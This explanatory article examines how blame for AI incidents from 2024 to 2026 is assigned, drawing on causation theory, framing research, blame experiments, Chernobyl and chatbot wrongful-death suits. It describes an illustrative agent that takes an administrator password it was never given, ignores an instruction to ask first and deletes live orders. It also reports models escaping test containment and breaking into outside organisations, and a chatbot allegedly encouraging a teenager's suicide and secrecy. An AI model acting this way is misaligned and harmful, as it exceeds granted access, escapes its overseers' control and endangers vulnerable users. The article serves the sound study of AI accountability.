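# Who is blamed for AI incidents: users, attackers, companies or the AI system

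## What it means to say who or what caused an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the use, failure or action of an AI system led to harm or plainly could have. Between 2024 and 2026, incidents ranged from the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots to cyberattacks in which AI models did most of the technical work. After each one, somebody made an attribution, a public statement of who or what had caused it, in a lawsuit, a company announcement, a security firm's report or a database of incidents. The stated cause may be a user, a hostile state, a company, a wrong setting or the AI system itself.

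Two different attributions can be true of the same event. In an invented example, a medical supplier uses an AI agent (a model that is given tools and a goal and chooses its own steps) to tidy its order records. The agent is told to archive duplicates and to ask before deleting anything. It finds one table locked, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to remove the lock and deletes 11,000 live orders. Hospitals wait two days for supplies.

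The supplier's auditor and an engineer who has read the agent's log give different but accurate accounts of the same incident. The auditor describes a company's negligence: "Staff left an administrator's password where any program could read it, and nobody had tested the backups." The engineer describes unwanted behaviour by the model: "The model took a credential that nobody had given it and ignored an instruction to ask first."

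### Cause, blame, liability and evidence

People who ask who was responsible for the lost orders may want to know any of four things, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to the others.

They may want to know what caused the harm. The password, the untested backups and the deletion were all causes, since the hospitals would probably have had their supplies if any one of these had been different.

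Moral blame depends instead on what people knew, what they could have done and what they owed to others. The employee who saved the password may deserve a little blame, and the manager who skipped the backup tests may deserve more. The folder deserves none. Philosophers have not settled whether a language model can deserve blame.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or face a penalty, and the law can impose it on someone nobody would blame. Product liability, for example, can make a manufacturer pay for a design defect, which is a danger in the product's design rather than a fault in a single unit. How to assign liability for harm by AI agents is still unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, lists this among the challenges for policymakers and describes it as especially hard when several agents interact, because investigators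 may be unable to tell when and how the failure occurred.

Another question is what the incident shows about the model, such as whether it would also bypass a lock at another company. The answer does not depend on the damage. If the backups had worked, there would have been nobody to compensate and little to blame anyone for, but the agent's log would contain the same evidence. A single log is weak evidence, though. The agent may have treated the shared folder as free to use, or the instruction to ask first may have dropped out of its context during a long session. Engineers would have to run the task many times, with variations, to find out whether the behaviour is a stable disposition.

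A company can be at fault even when its model is misaligned, and the same decisions can explain both. Misalignment, or alignment failure, means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended because of dispositions it acquired in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), traces it to two sources. In specification gaming, the training objective or data reward behaviour that the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data and then pursues it in new situations. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, which may arise because human raters gave higher ratings to answers that matched their own views. Developers choose the objective, the data and the raters.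 They also decide whether to release a model with known faults, and their customers decide what to connect it to. A finding of misalignment therefore does not rule out human fault, and may even be the best evidence of it.

### The categories

Misuse is harm that arises because a person uses an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that the user intentionally instruct the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A user who breaks a company's terms of service without meaning to harm anyone else meets the first definition but not the second.

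An accident is harm that nobody intended. Taken in that sense, the word leaves open whether anybody was careless.

Misconfiguration is a wrong setting in the system around a model, such as an open network path or too broad a permission. A sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems, is misconfigured if someone leaves a route to the internet open. There are good practical reasons to look at settings first. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to concentrate on where companies deploy an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. Settings are also faster to change, since a company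 can close a network path in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes much longer and may not work.

Misalignment is harder to establish from an incident report. Shah and colleagues define it as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if it comes from "intrinsic reasons", factors in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse, even if the model cannot put them into words. If the reason lies in the outside world, the harm is a mistake, as when an AI system tells a normally funny joke about death because it has no information that the user is at a funeral. On this account, misalignment for a given input can be assessed by examining the model alone, whereas assessing misuse and mistakes requires examining the circumstances of deployment. An investigation confined to permissions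 and network paths therefore cannot establish or rule out misalignment.

The same paper warns that its risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of a laboratory, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The scheme is meant to group risks by the countermeasures that work against them, not to assign fault.

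Loss of control ordinarily means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Specialists differ widely on how severe a situation must be to qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it excludes today's unwanted behaviour. According to the report, loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. A misconfigured sandbox provides the opportunity, but an investigator cannot infer the propensity from it.

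A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, uses a much broader definition, which includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions or operate beyond their intended scope. The supplier's agent would arguably meet the bill's definition, but it falls far short of the international report's threshold. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale that runs from "deviation", for harm that people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and difficult to contain, to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They fear that without an agreed definition some people will raise false alarms over minor events and others will miss early warnings. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies cases by intent, separating adversarial ones, in which an AI system works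 to undermine human control, from accidental ones, in which people become too dependent on AI systems or agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger and moves them to act. Even a serious event is not a warning shot unless it has that effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, gives the example of GTG-1002, a Chinese state hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate most of the work in several cyber operations. The news reached the front pages in November 2025 but, according to the essay, was almost forgotten by the new year.

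### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

People who worked on AI risk were dividing it into accidents and misuse well before these incidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division as the prevailing approach and thought it too narrow. They argued that both labels tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on that step too, through guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. They wanted to add a "structural" perspective, which looks at how competition and incentives push even competent people towards risky choices. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

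In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger objected to dividing existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparable, into accidents and misuse. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the developers, because the word suggests that nobody could have predicted it, when the risk was obvious. He thought "misuse" was also wrong, because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. In his view, almost nobody wants that, but people are willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later clarified that he objected mainly to pairing the two terms, because the pair leaves no room for negligence.

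Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" does suggest blame when it describes a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded much more like an excuse, since it implies that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" conveys a lack of blame outside the deployment of a technology or product. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that people who avoid the structural description will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

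Other participants disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because, as he understood it, it suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes countered that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island used the word in its title and still assigned a good deal of blame. Coutu guessed that the commission chose it to make clear that nobody suspected sabotage. Since usage varies, a writer who means that somebody was negligent should say so explicitly.

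Krueger was concerned that the choice of word could hide the fault of companies. In the same thread, Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness", terms chosen to expose that fault. Rob Bensinger objected that developers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the term did not apply to them. He also thought it would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI itself.

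### How a frame works

Communication researchers call this kind of selection framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes it as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier for readers to notice, understand and remember. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended support for the other side.

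The auditor's sentence about the medical supplier fits this pattern. The problem is an exposed password, the cause is careless staff, the judgement is negligence, and the remedy is a new password and a working backup. For the engineer, the problem is a model that bypasses access controls, the cause is its training, any blame falls on the developer that released it, and the remedy is to test the model and perhaps retrain it. The choice of frame has practical consequences because the remedies differ. A new password protects one supplier but leaves every other customer running the same model.

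Entman illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people, but by only 22 per cent when the researchers described the same options by the number who would die. Entman concludes that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes.

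Blame framing, by extension, means presenting an incident so that one party's fault stands out and other causes recede, which can be done without saying anything false. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs to what they read. A company statement that dwells on a user's error is evidence of how the company presented the incident, but separate evidence is needed to show whether regulators, journalists or researchers accepted that presentation.

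### Two opposite worries

The claim at issue is that attributing the incidents of 2024 to 2026 to people and settings kept them from counting as evidence about alignment. In the supplier's case, the company would accept the auditor's report and change the password, and the inquiry would close without anyone rerunning the task to see what the model does when it meets another access barrier.

To show that something similar happened in reality, one would have to find signs of a disposition in the model in the incident's records, and show that people overlooked them because of the attribution. A convenient press statement is not enough. Incidents can also go unheeded for other reasons. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers the untested suspicion that much depends on presentation, and above all on whether someone with authority says that an event matters. JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig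 described as the first ransomware operation known to be automated from end to end, got little attention outside a few specialist outlets. Anthropic's account of escapes by its Mythos model appeared deep in a 244-page document. If the suspicion is right, some incidents failed to register because hardly anyone heard of them, regardless of who was blamed.

The opposite worry is that blaming the AI excuses companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a real example, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first pointed to the brittle vision systems of such vehicles. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief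 executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Blaming the technology had drawn attention away from a decision by people, but that explanation could be corrected because it was wrong. The auditor's report on the lost orders is accurate, so no later discovery about the password would give anyone a reason to reopen the case.

Either worry may be justified in a particular incident, and sometimes both are.

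### Main cases, 2024 to 2026

In each of these cases, the first cause named is the one someone gave after the AI system's role in the event became public.

| Date | Event | First cause named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot | The product's design (his mother's lawsuit) |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT | The product's design (his parents' lawsuit) |
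| November 2025 (reported) | Hackers automate most of several cyber operations with Claude Code | A Chinese state group, GTG-1002 (Anthropic) |
| December 2025 | An Amazon Web Services system fails after changes by the company's own coding agent | User error (Amazon) |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | An intruder uses Claude and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies | A human attacker (security firms) |
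| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test break into the AI platform Hugging Face | Models that escaped containment (OpenAI) |
| July 2026 (disclosed) | Anthropic models break into three outside organisations during tests | Misconfigured tests (Anthropic) |

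## How one cause is chosen when several were needed

### The but-for test and its limit

Courts usually begin with the but-for test. A factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) taught the test to mock jurors (ordinary people who decide an invented case) using the example of a surgeon who operates with unwashed hands. The patient dies of an infection that clean hands would have prevented, so the failure to wash passes the test. Many harmless facts also pass it. In another of the paper's examples, a thief takes a pensioner's benefits, and one but-for cause of the loss is that the man lived long enough to retire. Under American negligence law, courts therefore also consider whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether the harm was foreseeable.

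Suppose a harm occurs only if an agent has a broad permission and takes a destructive action. For the medical supplier described earlier, the permission was access to the administrator's password and the action was deleting the orders. The agent could not have removed the lock without the password, and the password would have sat unused in its folder if the agent had not deleted the orders. Both the permission and the action pass the test, so anyone who calls one of them "the" cause must have a further reason.

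The test has the opposite problem when either of two faults would have been enough. For example, two wrong settings might each expose the same folder of patient records, which then leak. Correcting only one setting would have left the folder open, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though the settings caused the leak.

When an outcome has several causes, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* grades them by degree of responsibility. It counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain changes to the other facts. The factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

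| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| P and A were both necessary | 0 | 1 for P and 1 for A |
| Either of two wrong settings sufficed | 1 | 1/2 for each setting |
| A candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 for each supporter |
| A candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 for each supporter |

In the last row, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, this measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility within groups better than a simple but-for model.

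These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. P and A each score 1, and neither the supplier nor the agent's developer can lower its own score, the supplier by pointing out that the agent misbehaved or the developer by pointing to the password. The measure also does not break the tie between P and A.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and the marksmen don't know which. The man with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. In the supplier's case, if the employee who saved the password saw a 1 per cent chance that a program would use it destructively, the employee's degree of blame is 0.01. If security staff had sent warnings that should have raised the estimate to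 25 per cent, a lawyer could argue for 0.25. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which matter to moral judgement.

### What tips the choice

When several factors were needed, people often name the abnormal one as the cause. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, but people name the match. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) explain this in *Graded Causation and Defaults* by comparing imagined alternatives. The "best" cause is the one whose removal gives the more normal world, and a world where nobody strikes the match is more normal than one without oxygen. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what the rules require, and people easily switch between the two meanings.

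In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department in the story allowed assistants to take pens but told professors to buy their own. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant, although the problem would not have occurred unless both had taken a pen. When other researchers changed the story so that professors could also take pens, people became more willing to name the assistant as a cause, even though the assistant's conduct was the same.

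The same thing can happen with P and A. If companies normally give agents narrow permissions, the broad permission stands out and looks like the cause. If broad permissions are standard and agents nearly always ask before deleting anything, the deletion stands out. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that there is an objective fact about what depends on what, but that people may rank normality differently and must defend their ranking with reasons. So the supplier's auditor and engineer could accept the same log and name different causes. It also follows that as engineers get used to models ignoring instructions, they will see the same misbehaviour as less of a cause and the permission as more of one, even though the evidence about the model has not changed.

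Intention also affects which cause people choose. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that people looking for a cause favour free and deliberate human acts over natural events, and rate intended and foreseeable acts as more causal than unintended ones. This makes a hacker or a hostile state an easy cause to settle on, whereas it is much harder to establish whether an AI agent intends anything.

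When nobody intended the harm, people ask who should have prevented it and who could have. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues built these two questions, about obligation and capacity, into their path model of blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model by ranking parties according to whether they had both obligation and capacity, only one, or neither. In 84 per cent of 381 comparisons, mock jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault. Random shares would have produced this result in about 58 per cent. How people treat omissions also depends on obligation. If a neighbour fails to water an absent owner's flowers and they die, some philosophers count the omission as a cause only if she had promised to water them. On that view, the supplier's failure to test its backups counts as a cause because testing them was somebody's job.

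The choice of cause also depends on what people can fix. Halpern and Hitchcock report a proposal that people name a cause in order to find something suitable to correct. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents with this use in mind. System factors include training data and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors include the tools and information available to the agent, and therefore excessive access. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understands its task, decides or acts. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other factors. An investigator is supposed to examine the whole chain, but someone who stops at the easiest repair will usually blame a permission the agent was given.

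### Competing stories about the same harm

Parties to an incident have their own reasons to prefer one cause over another. The political scientist Deborah Stone described this competition between explanations in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She classified explanations of harm by whether the action was purposeful and whether the consequences were intended. Neither is true in an accidental story, such as an earthquake, and both are true in an intentional story, such as an assault. An inadvertent story combines a purposeful action with unintended consequences, and includes carelessness and neglect. Her fourth type, the mechanical story, covers harm that someone causes through an intermediary that acts without a will of its own, such as a machine doing what its owner designed it to do.

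The consequences of a loss depend largely on which causal story people accept. If they see the loss as an accident, nobody has to pay or change anything. If they see it as neglect, someone may have to do both, and if they see it as intentional, someone may be punished. A causal story can also give authority to whoever claims to know the remedy. Parties therefore try to change how an event is classified, as Amazon did when it attributed the outage involving its coding agent Kiro to user error.

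Stone classed machines that run amok as accidental causes, along with the weather. A company that says its model simply went wrong may therefore benefit from a story in which nobody is at fault. Misalignment fits better in her category of inadvertent causes, since it can result from developers' own choices.

### Experiments on blame

In five online experiments, Carro and Lagnado gave British and American adults a story about a user, an AI system and the hacking of bank accounts. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party. The second experiment varied who had made the decisions.

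| Who decided | Causation, user | Causation, AI | Blame, user | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

In the first of these versions, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they blamed the user nearly twice as much. In the other versions, participants put most of the blame on the AI, but a user who had asked only for money still received a blame rating of about 50.

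Swapping the roles showed that people judge humans and AI systems differently. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person's causal rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30. Even when the AI gave the full instruction to hack, participants rated the person who obeyed as more of a cause than the AI.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose to hack, this description reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done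 nothing different. An incident report could presumably shift readers' judgments in a similar way by listing more or fewer components. But participants read invented stories that specified who had decided what, which is often disputed in real incidents.

Courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign the fault they would have given to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to judge two of four invented cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked for a new division. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69, or 36 per cent, had at first given the AI some fault. In a case where an AI deleted data from a server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups,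 37 per cent of responses did so. One participant gave that AI 35 per cent of the fault but noted that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

One participant first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company answers for its AI, its share should rise to 55 and the others should stay the same. But when the fault was divided among only the other three, the participant gave 25 to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company had less fault than before. The victim or the user took on some of the AI's share in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. That figure would also count anyone who scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, which in this example gives about 12 to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user. The victim or the user gained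 more than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 responses, or 27 per cent.

The lower figure is the safer evidence that people shift blame, since the higher one assumes that the company should take all the blame. All the participants had university degrees and worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. In the interviews and comments reported in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants also found fault with the human in every scenario of bad behaviour by an AI, often asking why the person had not walked away or switched to another system.

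*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018, a preprint of work that appeared in a journal in 2020) reports three studies, with 786, 382 and 586 participants. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was the human or the machine. If both made a mistake, people in the first two studies blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 and 13 points. This difference disappeared in the third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the second study, the machine's blame rating was 76 in a fully autonomous car but 60 when a human was supposed to take over in an emergency, so the presence of a human seemed to reduce the blame placed on the machine.

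Awad and colleagues compare this with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, but the press focused on the driver and on a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. Other experiments conflict with those of Awad and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

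Outrage may also weaken when an algorithm makes the decision. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, compared reactions to sexist hiring by a person and by an algorithm. People felt less outrage about the algorithm, largely because they did not think it had a prejudiced motive, and were also less inclined to hold the company liable. Unlike the effect in the car studies, this one protects the company without moving the blame to a user.

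### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of the cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand. Automation had given them little practice at doing so in those conditions, but public accounts focused on their errors.

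The results of Awad and colleagues fit this description, and so do the mock jurors who moved an AI's share of fault to its user. In Carro and Lagnado's study, however, participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the crime, so a person does not take the blame merely by being nearby. The risk of taking the blame seems greatest for someone who was supposed to supervise the system, such as an employee who approves an agent's changes too fast to check them.

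In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) worry about the reverse, that companies will scapegoat the algorithm. But they think public blame of AI systems contains useful information. Complaints that nobody knows how a system works suggest a lack of transparency. Complaints that people could not overrule it suggest that it has too much authority. Moral condemnation suggests that its design, training or use was morally unacceptable. Killoran and Park trace each kind of complaint to people's decisions, because they hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible.

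### How the explanation of Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started. They ran the fourth reactor at very low power with most of its control rods withdrawn. These rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

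Soviet experts presented their account to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna that August. The agency's nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, based its report INSAG-1 (1986) largely on that account. INSAG-1 put most weight on the operators' errors and breaches of the rules, but acknowledged that features of the reactor had made the consequences worse. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the station's director and two senior engineers to ten years' imprisonment.

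The reactor had two dangerous properties. As its cooling water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, which produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections below the absorbing material. When fully withdrawn rods entered the core, the graphite first displaced water in the lower core and could briefly increase the reaction there, so pressing the emergency shutdown button could add to a surge. Engineers had observed this effect at the Ignalina station in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl.

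INSAG's revised report, INSAG-7 (1992), followed further Soviet investigations. It moved the emphasis to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule had existed. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators' judgement, and described a poor safety culture among the organisations that designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors.

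The operators' actions were as much a but-for cause in 1992 as in 1986, but the standard of normality had changed. Without a rule against low power, running the reactor that way looked less like a violation, while a shutdown system that could increase power looked much more abnormal than before. INSAG had also relied at first on information from the state whose institutions had designed the reactor. When an AI company investigates its own model, outsiders similarly rely on the company's information, and Anthropic also later revised its first explanation of break-ins during tests.

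The early emphasis on operators did not stop Soviet engineers from modifying the control rods and fuel of other reactors of the same type. They began soon after the accident, years before INSAG-7 appeared. They could do this because they knew the design, whereas foreign readers of INSAG-1 had only the Soviet account.

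## Chatbot deaths in court

Families who sue over a death linked to a chatbot usually blame the product's design, as INSAG's second report on Chernobyl blamed the reactor's. American product liability law encourages this, because a family does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and its lawyers can present the chatbot's replies as the results of decisions the company made months earlier. Companies usually respond that the user misused the product.

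### The Raine family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. Their *Complaint* (2025), by Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, quotes conversations in which Adam told ChatGPT about his anxiety and later about wanting to die. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to draft a note, and urged him to keep his plans hidden when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover them and stop him.

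The parents bring seven claims.

| Claim | What the Raines must establish |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | The design was unsafe and contributed to the death, whether or not OpenAI was careless |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew of or could have known of |
| Negligent design | A reasonable company would have designed the product more carefully |
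| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company would have warned users |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI engaged in unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Wrongful death | The parents suffered their own losses because of OpenAI's wrongdoing |
| Survival action | Adam could have sued for his own losses if he had lived |

The Raines object to five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: a memory that kept personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, heightened sycophancy, replies that prompted users to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability. They say OpenAI intended these features to foster psychological dependence, and that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. According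 to the *Complaint*, Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and OpenAI cut the planned safety evaluation from months to one week.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, also by Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, later added an account of changes to OpenAI's written instructions for its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced that rule five days before the launch of GPT-4o. The new instruction told the model to let users feel heard and never to change or quit the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and messages containing self-harm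 language increased tenfold. The timing fits the family's theory, but his use may also have risen because his condition was getting worse.

### From a harmful reply to a design defect

To prove a design defect, the plaintiffs' lawyers have to trace the harmful reply to a feature that the company chose and could have made differently, and then persuade a jury that the feature made the product defective. The harmful reply is not in itself a defect. In California, a product is defective if it fails either of two tests that the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

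Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Raines argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage his suicide during a crisis. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product ought to be. Jurors know what they expect of a homework helper, but OpenAI could reply that they can't judge from everyday experience how reliably a language model can recognise danger over thousands of messages.

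Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. Once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. The Raines say that OpenAI already had a safer design, because ChatGPT automatically cut off requests for copyrighted material. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, yet no safety mechanism ended the conversations or notified his parents.

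Lawyers have since used the copyright comparison in a suit over Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly helped her to stop taking her medicine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their argument that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text but let users override its guidance on medical advice. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, but weaker evidence that a refusal would have protected Adam, since someone cut off during a crisis may have nobody else to turn to. A jury might find other safeguards more convincing, such as an alert to a parent.

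In their failure-to-warn claims, the Raines say that warnings about emotional dependence and the limits of ChatGPT's safety features would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use of it. These claims do not require the Raines to show that a better design was possible, but they still have to show that somebody would have acted on a warning.

Causation may be the hardest element to prove. California juries ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but in most cases this includes the but-for test: a factor is not substantial if the harm would have happened without it. Courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, although a defendant may remain liable if the suicide was foreseeable. The chat logs help the Raines because they record what ChatGPT wrote and how Adam replied, up to his last hours, but they cannot show what he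 would have done with a more cautious chatbot or without one.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Before a jury can apply either test, a court has to accept that the chatbot is a product, and judges have long hesitated to extend product liability to words. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher for a defective product, because product liability does not cover the ideas in a book.

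The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the characters' replies. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, the alleged defects had made them possible.

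Character Technologies also argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the app's output. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage of the case that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

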